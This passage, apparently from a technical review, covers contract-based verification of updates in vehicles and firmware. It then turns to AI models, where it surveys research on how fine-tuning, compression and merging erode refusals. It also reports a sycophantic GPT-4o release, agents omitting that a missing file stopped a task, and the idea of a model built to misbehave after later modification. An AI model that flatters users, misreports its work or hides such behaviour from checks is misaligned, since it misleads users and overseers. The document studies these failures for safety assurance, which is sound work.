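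Grüttner and colleagues also found a single time limit too crude for modern processors, because the same program can take a different amount of time on each run. They instead specify a distribution of running times and how far measured times may depart from it.

### Twenty updates, nine with problems

*Safety Analysis of Over-the-air Updates for CPS* (Bisceglia, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) tested contract checking on more kinds of machine software. It extended THEANO, a tool that analyses requirements tables, which list the conditions that must hold before a component acts and the results that must follow. The extended tool could check whether an updated component's contract allowed it to replace the old component safely.

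The researchers wrote 20 updates for the Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Problems, a set of control-software examples used to compare tools. The analysis found problems in 9 of the 20. After the researchers corrected these, THEANO confirmed that all 20 were safe. Each analysis took less than a minute.

The speed is encouraging, and the result shows that a tool can catch mistakes in the contracts engineers write. But Bisceglia and colleagues wrote the updates themselves, so 9 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often real updates fail. Their safety proof also assumes that the new component satisfies its contract, which someone still has to show.

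### What a compatibility check cannot find

The cruise-control correction fixed a fault that no compatibility check can find. In the scenario of Guissouma and colleagues, the contract limited acceleration to between −3.5 and 2 metres per second squared, but the old controller sometimes braked or accelerated harder than that. The contract itself was correct and compatible with all the others, so the faulty controller would have passed the check every time.

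The repair didn't change the contract either, so the table shows no contract checks for it. The engineers added a limiter to the controller and then simulated a drive to confirm that it now stayed within the range. A company that checked only compatibility could not have distinguished the repaired controller from the broken one.

Testing the new component takes much longer than comparing contracts. Bombarda and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Bisceglia's and includes General Motors staff, simulated two driver-assistance functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They used seven vehicles and 22 driving scenarios, and the full set of 224 tests took about 59 hours.

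They tried to reduce this by reusing results from before the update. For each test, they measured how close the old version had come to breaking a requirement, such as staying at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead. After an update, they ran the tests with the narrowest margins first. Where several vehicles had behaved similarly in a scenario, they could test only the one with the narrowest margin.

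On average across five updates, skipping tests saved up to 3.3 hours, and the tests that were run still found 78.8% of the failures. For cruise control, a cautious setting saved time without missing any failures. For lane keeping, every setting missed some failures because the vehicles differed more from one another. The old margins were also less reliable after a major change to the software's structure. A manufacturer can therefore use them to decide which tests to run first, but it risks missing failures if it skips the rest.

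### How a device can trust a proof from elsewhere

A car that checks only contracts relies on the laboratory having proved its half. Update systems normally use a digital signature, which shows that the update came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show whether the software is safe. Keys also leak, and *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification* (Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Nvidia, Samsung and the computer maker MSI.

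*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed a stronger method called proof-carrying code. It is meant to let the kernel, the core of an operating system, safely run a program from a stranger. The kernel publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may use only certain areas of memory. The stranger sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.

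The kernel computes from the program's instructions what must be true for the program to obey the policy, then checks that the proof establishes it. Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking one only requires confirming mechanically that each step follows from the ones before. The kernel needs no signature or trusted third party. If someone changes the program, the proof will usually no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the changed program also obeys the policy.

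With proof-carrying code, the receiving device can check for itself that an update satisfies its contract, at least for properties provable from the code. The car in Holthusen and colleagues' system does not make this check, because the proof stays in the laboratory.

Tacchella and colleagues adapted the idea to firmware, the built-in software of industrial devices. They started from SUIT, an internet standard in which each update comes with a signed description called a manifest. To this they added a list of the update's software components and a Behavioral Certification Manifest, which is a list of formal proofs. The device handles an update as follows:

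1. It checks the signature.
2. It looks up the listed components in a database of known security flaws.
3. It checks every proof, either by itself or with the help of a trusted server.
4. It installs the update only if all these checks succeed.

The device checks that each proof is valid but, unlike in Necula and Lee's method, does not work out from the firmware what the proof should show. A dishonest firmware maker could therefore attach valid proofs about something else. To prevent this, Tacchella and colleagues add an independent "Proof Author", who produces the proofs and signs them with a different key. An attacker would then have to compromise both parties, but the device still depends on their signatures.

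They demonstrated two kinds of proof. The first shows that programs sharing a device have separate areas of memory. The second concerns control flow, the possible orders in which a program can run its blocks of instructions. A strict version requires the update to keep the old program's control flow exactly, while a looser version allows new paths as long as the old ones remain. Checking control flow can reveal that an attacker has inserted a call to a malicious function.

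However, two programs with the same control flow can behave very differently. Tacchella and colleagues give the example of a program that prints a personal greeting if the user supplies at least one name. An update that requires exactly one name changes what the program does but not its control flow. Similarly, an update could change a braking program's trigger distance from 60 metres to 6 and still pass the check. A neural network with entirely new weights could also pass, because the program that runs it usually carries out the same instructions whatever the weights are.

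Even these limited proofs can be large. The proof for a function with 8 blocks of instructions took up 418 kilobytes, and the proof for one with 64 blocks took up 104 megabytes, about 250 times as much. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small computer comparable to a powerful industrial device, ten sample updates took between 6 seconds and 6 minutes to check. The samples exclude the 104-megabyte proof because the device ran out of memory and could not check it within 10 minutes. An owner would have to send such a proof to a server and trust the result.

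### Why the method suits vehicles

These systems depend on clear interfaces. Each component in the parking example lists the services it needs and the services it offers, and a shared catalogue defines what each service means. A language model, by contrast, accepts and returns text whether the customer wants a refund or medical advice. Two versions can have identical interfaces and still handle these requests differently, so a deployer learns much less from comparing interfaces for a language model than for a path calculator.

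They also depend on the platform staying the same. A worst-case running time applies to one type of processor, and Holthusen and colleagues allow a task to run only on a type that its contract covers. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can record the hardware and numerical precision and keep them fixed, but a customer of a hosted model usually cannot, because the host may change the serving system without telling anyone.

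Timing guarantees are especially easy to combine. Engineers can add limits of 50, 200 and 500 milliseconds and know that the total will not exceed 750. Error rates are harder to combine because the result depends on whether the errors are related, which the separate contracts do not show. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests and a filter misses 5%. If the mistakes are unrelated, only 0.05% of dangerous requests get a harmful answer. If the filter misses every request that the model wrongly answers, the figure is 1%, or 20 times as high.

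Finally, a single manufacturer often controls both the development of an update and its checking in the field. In the system of Guissouma and colleagues, the manufacturer writes the contracts, approves the combinations, runs the servers and receives a report when a car detects a breach. It can then correct the module or return the car to the previous version. On a ship, several companies have to agree on the contracts first, and each has designs it wants to protect. An AI developer and its customers are in a position similar to that of the companies on a ship. A retailer can report that a hosted model has started inventing refund policies, but it cannot repair the model, and it can return to the old version only while the developer still offers it.

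## What does a small change do to a model's safety?

Fine-tuning may make a model stop refusing requests that the developer had taught it to refuse, even though it usually changes the weights only slightly and leaves most answers much the same. The old version's test results may therefore not cover the new one, just as nobody expects a perception module's test results to cover its replacement.

Researchers test how a small change affects safety by sending the model harmful requests before and after the change. They report either how many requests it refuses or the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that get a harmful answer.

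### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers than before, although the training data was innocuous.

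Training on a small amount of harmless data can make a model much easier to attack. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They also gave two copies of the model extra safety training, which lowered the rate to 0%. After training on the same 100 examples, one copy reached 85.7% and the other 59.6%, so a perfect score before the update was a poor guide to how well a model would resist attacks after it.

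This harsh procedure changed every weight in the model and cut its score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 55%, a drop that a deployer would probably notice. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, used a gentler procedure, training an adapter with a single pass through the data. They tried 16 combinations of model and subject and measured the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the change in percentage points.

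| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Everyday instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but by very different amounts. Training on code barely affected Qwen3 but left Llama 3.2 refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. A deployer could not have predicted the size of the drop from the kind of training data alone.

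Results are more mixed for published fine-tuned models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared 12 downloadable models with the official versions from the same families. Safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average in the Llama family and 0.7 points higher in the Qwen family, but the Qwen models had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. One Qwen model gained 18 points on safety but lost 30 on answering harmless requests, which would make it a poor customer-service agent. The sample includes models that people made unsafe on purpose, so these averages do not describe a typical fine-tune.

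A small change can also improve or worsen behaviour other than refusal. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on code improved a model's Python but made it more prone to stereotypes. Another combination of data and model improved behaviour that the training was not meant to change.

General tests can miss the damage that matters most to a particular deployer. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, which looks tolerable. But it refused none of the requests designed to make it break fair-lending rules, and 96% of its answers to them used protected characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision. Before this training, the model had already done this in 67% of its answers, so it was never fit for the job, and the lender could not have learned that from a good score on general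 safety tests.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

Some of the variation is due to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, produced 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the examples. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly always made the models comply with more of the 440 unsafe requests in the test, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

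The choice of test can affect the result more than the seed does. After training on medical data, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one of Seth and colleagues' test sets and 22.1% in another. A deployer that ran only the first set might have accepted the model.

The scoring is also uncertain, because other language models usually do it. Han and Takahashi used three models as judges, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Relying on a single judge could make a repair look harmful instead of helpful, even with the same answers. Fraser and colleagues also found that answers counted as compliance can be harmless, such as a bland response to a request for hate speech.

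These problems make small differences between two versions hard to interpret. They cannot explain away a fall from 78% to 14%.

### Filters and models that see images

A deployer might leave the main model unchanged and rely on a filter. Many filters are also language models, known as guard models, and companies can fine-tune them for their own business. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate against one of them, WildGuard, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% across four test sets.

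Their most dramatic result is less reliable. Refusals by IBM's Granite Guardian fell from 85% to 0%, but this figure comes from 20 prompts and a search for refusal phrases. Guard models normally return a verdict such as "unsafe" instead of an apology, so the search misses many of their verdicts. Meta's LlamaGuard scored only 5% before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards. Alpaca is also an odd choice of training data for a filter, because it trains a model to follow instructions rather than classify them. The WildGuard result is still a warning that a product can become less safe without any change to its main model if its filter lets through twice as many harmful requests.

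Models that accept images need tests with images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated subjects, and an automated judge scored the worst of three answers from 0 (no misalignment) to 100. The average score was 71 for questions with pictures and 41 for text-only questions.

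With the smallest adapter, the model scored 39.12 with pictures but only about 1 on text, so a text-only check would have passed it. The paper also reports 39.12 for a larger adapter trained on data that was only 10% harmful, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The training data was openly harmful, so the experiment shows that damage can spread beyond the subject of that data, but not that harmless pictures would cause it.

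### Compression and merging

The evidence on compression is more limited and less consistent. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a single request, for a phishing message, that a small Qwen model refused at 16 bits per weight and fulfilled at 4 bits. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes weakened refusals and sometimes strengthened them, and in which moderate 4-bit compression could make a model more trustworthy.

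A host can also compress the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model stores while it reads and writes. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), safety can then drop sharply at a level of compression that differs from model to model. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal these drops. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that social bias grew while the usual quality measures looked normal. An engineer who checks only the quality of a compressed model may therefore miss a loss of safety.

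Merging combines the weights of several models or adapters without further training. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that a merged model can inherit misalignment from one source model along with skills from the others. Two adapters that each passed a safety test would need another test after being merged.

All these changes are accidents, but someone can also prepare a model that passes its checks and misbehaves only after a later modification.

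### Why refusals break

Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning damages. Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises a harmful request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They tested this by copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing over complying. The damage therefore seems to be near the output, which would explain why refusals are quick to break and to repair.

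They also made the damaged models begin every answer with an apology, which cut the attack success rate of one copy from 59.6% to 2.1%. This is weaker evidence because a model that has just apologised is likely to refuse regardless of what it has recognised.

Hossain and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Granite Guardian. After fine-tuning, they found no difference inside the model between harmful and harmless requests. But the model produced only incoherent text, so the training may simply have broken it.

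Researchers also disagree about which examples do the damage. One explanation is that it comes from examples whose gradients, the directions in which they push the weights, conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples with the least conflict, and the attack success rate still reached 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. Conflict increases the damage, but a deployer can't prevent the damage by removing the examples that conflict most.

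Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, instead tracked how weights changed during training. They first trained a model on openly harmful data to see which direction its weights moved. Training Qwen3 8B on ordinary Dolly examples then moved its weights steadily in the same direction.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that harmless data did serious damage only when the training reversed a strong tendency to refuse and the model could not learn the new answers from some superficial feature of the examples. Data that met both conditions raised Llama 3.1 8B's average harm score from about 1 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 5. A content filter flagged none of these examples. The model also refused everyday requests about as rarely as before, so routine use would not have exposed the problem.

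Ordinary Alpaca data hardly changed the score in that study, which is hard to reconcile with the 75.4% attack success rate that Guo and colleagues measured. The training method may explain part of the gap. When Guo and colleagues trained an adapter instead of the whole model, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples, and Wang, Hu and colleagues also used adapters in several experiments. But Seth and colleagues used adapters too, and they saw refusals fall by 26 to 44 points after training on everyday instructions.

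Fraser and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on answers it had written itself was far less harmful than one fine-tuned on the original answers to the same questions. New content or style therefore seems to do more damage than training itself. However, nobody has turned this into a reliable guide to safe data. Earlier work that Fraser and colleagues cite found mathematical formats to be among the most damaging, but maths did little harm in Seth and colleagues' table.

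### Does a smaller change do less harm?

Within a single fine-tune, a smaller weight change usually does less harm to safety. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) applied only part of the weight change from a harmless fine-tune. The full change raised the rate of harmful answers in Korean by 14.1 points in one run. A quarter of it raised the rate by 4.0 points on average over three runs, with no detectable loss of skill at the fine-tuning task.

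Two random changes of the same size as the full change moved the rate by only +0.3 and −0.3 points. So the direction of a change matters as well as its size, and a small change can be more harmful than a large one.

Harm also doesn't grow in proportion to how far the weights move. In the experiment on Qwen3 8B, the weights first moved quickly in the harmful direction while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. A deployer that updates its model every month could see little harm from the first few updates and then see safety fall sharply after the next, even if all the updates were equally small.

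The size of a change is an even less reliable guide to lost safety when comparing different models. In the guard model experiment, WildGuard's internal states moved the least of the three, yet its refusals fell from 35% to 5%. Granite Guardian's internal states moved nearly twice as far as WildGuard's under a protective training method, but it still refused 75% of the time. Han and Takahashi likewise found only a weak relationship between how far a model's weights had moved and how much worse it performed overall.

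The amount of training data is also a poor guide to how much an update affects safety. When Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights, 5,000 examples gave an attack success rate of 71.2%, slightly below the rate for 100 examples. When they trained an adapter instead, the rate rose from 2.4% with 100 examples to 44.8% with 5,000, so a small trial would have missed most of the risk.

A contract therefore cannot guarantee that the old results still hold whenever the weights change by less than 1%, unless someone has proved that every model within that range meets the specification. Certified regions are based on this kind of proof.

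### Repair patches

If fine-tuning weakens refusals, a deployer can try to put them back. The simplest method, task arithmetic, compares a model before and after safety training and adds the difference to the fine-tuned model:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (weights after safety training − weights before it)

The number α sets the strength of the patch. Seth and colleagues tried the patch on a medical assistant whose refusal rate had fallen from 87.0% to 57.5%. With α at 0.2, the patch took three seconds and raised the rate to 72.0%, with almost no loss of medical knowledge. In a separate run at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and the score on medical questions to 20.7%, so a repair can apparently do more damage than the fine-tune.

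More training can work better. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 10 safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Seth and colleagues used a method that trains a model away from harmful answers, and the Llama model whose refusal rate had fallen to 13.6% then refused 99.1% of harmful requests. The original model refused 78.1%, so the method produced a third model rather than restoring the original. Seth and colleagues warn that a higher refusal rate alone does not certify safety, because a model can refuse harmless requests too.

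Han and Takahashi wanted a patch that a company could make once and use on a whole family of models. Their patch raised the average safety score of the Llama models by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it, but three of the eight models performed worse overall with it. In a family of larger models, with 27 billion weights each, the patch improved safety by 5.6 points but worsened the handling of harmless requests by 7.6 points.

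Hossain and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by penalising changes to the internal features that separate harmful from harmless requests. WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below the original 9.2%. But it rose from 0% to 10% on requests involving physical harm, probably because the examples used to protect the model covered that subject poorly.

All these tests used fixed lists of requests, not attackers who adapt to the repaired model. Seth and colleagues ran each repair with one random seed and did not test whether it still works after another round of fine-tuning. Patching requires access to the weights, so customers of a hosted model can't do it. A deployer that patches its model has changed it again and has to retest it.

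### When the developer makes the change

Developers have more tests and staff than deployers, but their updates can still go wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it so sycophantic that it endorsed users' doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the results of OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

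The old evaluation was correct about GPT-4o, but it had never measured the property that changed. A contract based on those tests would also have omitted that property, so the new model could have satisfied every clause.

A developer that looks only at the average score can also overlook a loss that its tests measure. For example, the average would barely change if a new version did as well as the old one on most tests but, in two, more often failed to mention that a missing file had stopped it from finishing a task.

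OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that make such omissions much rarer. Because the improvement depends on these instructions as well as the model, a company that uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its own product, with its own prompt, cannot assume it will get the same behaviour.

### What happens to the guarantee

In contract terms, a fine-tuned, compressed, merged or repaired model is a new component and does not inherit the old model's guarantee, however similar the two models are.

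A careful developer would therefore include unchanged weights and a stated numerical precision in the assumption. This keeps the developer from promising more than it can support, but a deployer that fine-tunes the model breaks the assumption and loses the guarantee. The deployer then has to establish a new guarantee by testing the model in the exact form customers will use, after any compression or repair.

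The alternative is to enforce the guarantee outside the model. A retailer can set a refund limit in its payment software, and the limit will hold however the model's weights change. A promise never to give dangerous advice is much harder to enforce this way, because a filter has to recognise the advice and may itself be a fine-tuned model.

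## Can a contract be written for a learned component, and do such contracts combine?

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples. It will get some cases wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Researchers have therefore weakened the supplier's promise, either by limiting it to inputs that a computer has checked or by attaching a probability to it.

### Contracts for regions of input

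Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed contracts that cover only part of what a network might see. They start from inputs with known correct answers and group nearby inputs that share the same answer. Each group defines a region with a centre c and a radius r. A program called a solver then tries to prove that the network gives that answer everywhere in the region, including on inputs nobody has tried. If the proof succeeds, the region supplies a contract:

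|x − c| < r ⇒ label(x) = label(c)

The assumption is that the input x lies in the region, and the guarantee is the answer.

They tried this on ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each of its networks takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and picks one of five instructions. The solver proved that the network never picks a wrong instruction in 125 regions, and that in each of 52 others it never picks one particular wrong instruction. Under one contract, the network picks "clear of conflict" for every input whose five scaled values differ from the region's centre by at most 0.28 in total.

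A second example shows how such a contract fits into a larger proof. A car must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle guarantees this if the perception module reports red. The region contracts guarantee that the module reports red for every image close enough to known pictures of a red light. Together, the contracts prove that the car stops in time, but only for those images. For any other image, the car needs a guard, a program that detects inputs outside the regions and takes a safe action.

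The guard may have to handle many cases, because the solver's computation can grow very quickly with the size of the network. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, while a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. For language, a region of similar sentences is also a poor basis for a contract. Two nearly identical pictures usually show the same thing, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the correct answer.

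An update also takes a lot of work, because new weights require a new proof for every region, although the contract for the brakes and the vehicle stays valid.

### Contracts that hold with a probability

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) lets a component break its contract sometimes. It describes the surroundings with a program that generates random scenes, including traffic and weather. The probability that a component satisfies its contract is the share of the resulting runs that either meet the guarantee or break the assumption.

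Nobody can try every run, so each piece of evidence gives a lower bound p on that probability, together with a confidence c. If c is 99%, the method gives a bound above the true probability in at most 1% of uses. The evidence can be a set of tests, a computer-checked proof (which gives p = 1), or a stated assumption, such as a sensor maker's specification.

When two components have bounds p₁ and p₂, both keep their contracts with probability at least

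p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If a perception module satisfies its contract in at least 97% of runs and the brakes satisfy theirs in at least 99%, both do so in at least 96% of runs, because their failure rates add up to at most 4%, whether or not the failures are related. The confidence in this combined bound is the product of the confidences in the two separate bounds, provided that the evidence for each component is gathered independently.

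Under this kind of contract, a run that breaks the assumption counts as a success, so a contract about rare conditions is easy to satisfy. If fog occurs in 2% of runs, a module that detects nothing in fog still satisfies a contract about fog with 98% probability.

The probability also depends on the mix of scenes. A contract for dry roads holds on any dry road, but a figure of 97% from a place with little rain may be wrong in a rainy city, even if the module has not changed and every stated assumption still holds. The deployer's mix of scenes is therefore part of the assumption.

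### A separate guarantee for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, deal with both problems by giving a component a separate guarantee for each operating situation, such as clear daytime or fog at dawn. Each guarantee consists of three numbers that add up to 1. After r successes and s failures in a situation, they are:

- belief that the component works: r / (r + s + 2)
- belief that it fails: s / (r + s + 2)
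- uncertainty: 2 / (r + s + 2)

The best estimate of the success rate is normally the first number plus half of the third.

They applied this to a program that finds people in pictures taken from cars. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 people and missed 17. That gives a belief of 0.21 that it works, a belief of 0.71 that it fails and an uncertainty of 0.08, so the estimated success rate is 25%. The estimate was 65% in clear daytime and 58% on rainy nights. Across all 24,650 people in the test pictures it was also 65%, with almost no uncertainty, so the overall figure doesn't reveal the weakness in fog.

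The division also lets a deployer reuse a supplier's results. Suppose a delivery company drives half the time in clear daylight and half on rainy nights. Without running any tests, it can estimate that the program will find about 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 58% ≈ 62% of people. The estimate holds only if the success rate is steady within each situation and the company can tell which situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog rose. They evaluated one component at a time and left combining several components to future work.

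### Contracts for language-model agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides the rules in a contract into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. This allows for an agent that breaks a small rule in one message and corrects the mistake in the next. The contract also lists preconditions, which serve as the assumption, and corrective actions for broken soft rules.

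An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" the contract if two conditions hold for sessions that start with the preconditions met:

- With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule during the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it follows drops below 1 − δ, the share is back at that level within k steps.

Suppose a retailer sets p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 2. Its agent has one hard rule, never to refund more than the authorised amount, and five soft rules about tone and explanations. The agent may break one soft rule at any time, because following four of the five meets the 80% threshold. If it breaks two, it has two steps to recover. The contract is weakest on the hard rule, because with p = 0.95 an agent that handles 10,000 sessions a month can refund too much in 500 of them and still satisfy the contract. The retailer would therefore want a much higher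 p for refunds than for tone.

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with seven models. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, and the share of successful recoveries from soft violations ranged from 17% to 100%, with the strongest models at the top. The paper also reports that agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This result is not very informative, since an agent without a contract had no means of reporting a violation.

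### What an interface contract can state

All these contracts need a way to tell whether a given run was good. Some promises come with one, as the table shows.

| Promise | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| The distance is correct to within 2 metres | The true distance, from a survey or a simulator |
| Every reply follows a fixed format | The definition of the format |
| The agent uses only approved tools | A list of tools and a log of tool calls |
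| The agent spends at most $50 | A log of payments |
| The model gives no harmful advice | A judgement about what the reader could do with it |
| The model is honest | The facts, and what the model had reason to believe |
| The model handles any customer's question well | A description of every possible question |

Researchers have made good progress on the first four rows. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) includes limits on money, computation and time in an agent's contract. These limits combine simply. If an agent with a $50 budget gives $30 to one helper and $20 to another, the total cannot exceed $50, whatever the helpers do. Xiao and colleagues write contracts that cover the sequence of an agent's tool calls, which software can read exactly, but not the agent's prose.

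The last three rows are harder, each for a different reason. Harm depends on who is asking. A medicine's safe dose is useful information for a nurse, but it could also help someone poison a relative. Honesty depends on more than the text, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. The last promise has no usable assumption, because nobody can list everything a customer might type in the way a contract for brakes can list speed and road surface.

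*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) offers a partial solution to this. Its contracts allow for the many forms good conduct can take by describing a class of acceptable outcomes, together with a procedure that grades everything the agent did. For a refund request, the agent could satisfy the contract by paying the refund, by refusing and citing the policy, or by passing the case to a human.

It leaves open how to grade a harmful or dishonest answer. The grader is often another language model, and in one experiment described earlier, three such judges agreed on only 22.4% of answers. A contract that relies on a judge also changes meaning whenever someone updates the judge, so the parties would have to name the judge's exact version in the contract and keep that version available.

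Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that engineers should concentrate formal proofs on components and properties for which they can specify correctness. They want a perception module to accompany a label such as "pedestrian" with the location, the time, the uncertainty and the conditions under which the report is reliable, and to output "unknown" when those conditions fail. They add that a contract for a learned component only documents what the component should do.

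### How much work a partial contract saves

Contracts can be useful without covering every component or condition. Vin and colleagues show this with an emergency braking system that uses the median reading from three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does the same if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a camera with a learned model and no guarantee. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate whatever reading the camera gives, because it can't fall outside the range between the radar and laser readings.

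Both makers' conditions held in 35% of the simulated scenes. The researchers proved the perception contract for those scenes and spent all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could show that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs, compared with 91.55% after eight hours of testing the car as a whole. The divided approach exceeded 91.55% within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, it lowered the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%.

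These figures come from simplified simulations and depend on the makers' guarantees being true. But because the proof doesn't rely on the camera, an updated camera model needs no tests in the 35% of scenes that the proof covers. It still needs tests in the remaining scenes, which have rain, snow or narrow vehicles.

The shortcut works because whether a scene belongs to the proved part can be determined at the start of the simulation. A deployer of a language model would likewise have to sort requests before the model answers them. A refund form with an order number is easy to sort, but an angry complaint in free text is hard. Our retailer could still cap refunds in its payment software and skip testing refund amounts after each update. It would have to keep testing whether the model invents policies, which is probably the larger job.

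### Two copies of one model

Deployers often use a second model to check the first, expecting that both will rarely fail at once. Bhardwaj's contract framework for agents relies on a similar idea. It multiplies the agents' probabilities of keeping their contracts, so if two agents each keep theirs 95% of the time and the handover between them is faultless, both would do so at least 90.25% of the time. This requires compatible formats and permissions, and it also requires that the second agent's success does not depend on the first agent's inner workings once the handover is sound.

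*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that requirement in 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions were retail and banking tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights. The second agent ran Mistral Small in 6,000 missions, a smaller Mistral model in another 6,000, and a Google model in the remaining 6,000.

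| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, if unrelated | Both failed, measured | Both failed, when either did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 15% | 36% | 90% |
| Ministral 8B, same company | 39% | 51% | 20% | 38% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Google | 38% | 37% | 14% | 33% | 79% |

Two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the missions where either failed. Pairing two different models reduced the overlap, but choosing them from different companies did not reliably change it further. The figure for Ministral is the lowest only because this weaker model often failed alone. A measure that corrects for unequal failure rates shows no clear difference between the last two rows.

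When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's mistake can cause the second's. That cannot fully explain why copies of one model fail together, because they still did so when Bhardwaj and colleagues ran agents side by side, with no view of each other's work. However, each replacement model differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as identity, so the researchers could not fully separate the two effects.

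The overlap matters most for a backup. Suppose two agents each fail 5% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in 5% × 5% = 0.25% of cases. With an overlap of 90%, the joint failure rate j has to satisfy

j / (5% + 5% − j) = 0.9,

which gives j ≈ 4.7%, about 19 times as high. The second agent would catch only about one in 19 of the first agent's failures.

That calculation is an illustration, because the overlap depends on how often agents fail. In a smaller test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the two agents failed on 1.7% and 5.9% of missions, and the overlap was 29%. Those agents ran different models, so the test did not measure how two copies of a strong model would behave. In the example, an overlap of 29% would still give a joint failure rate of 2.3%, nine times the rate for unrelated failures.

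If both agents have to succeed, the system is more reliable when their failures tend to occur together. With the 90% overlap, at least one agent fails in 5.3% of cases, compared with 9.75% if the failures are unrelated. Multiplying the success rates therefore gives a cautious estimate for a chain of steps, but multiplying the failure rates overestimates how much a backup helps.

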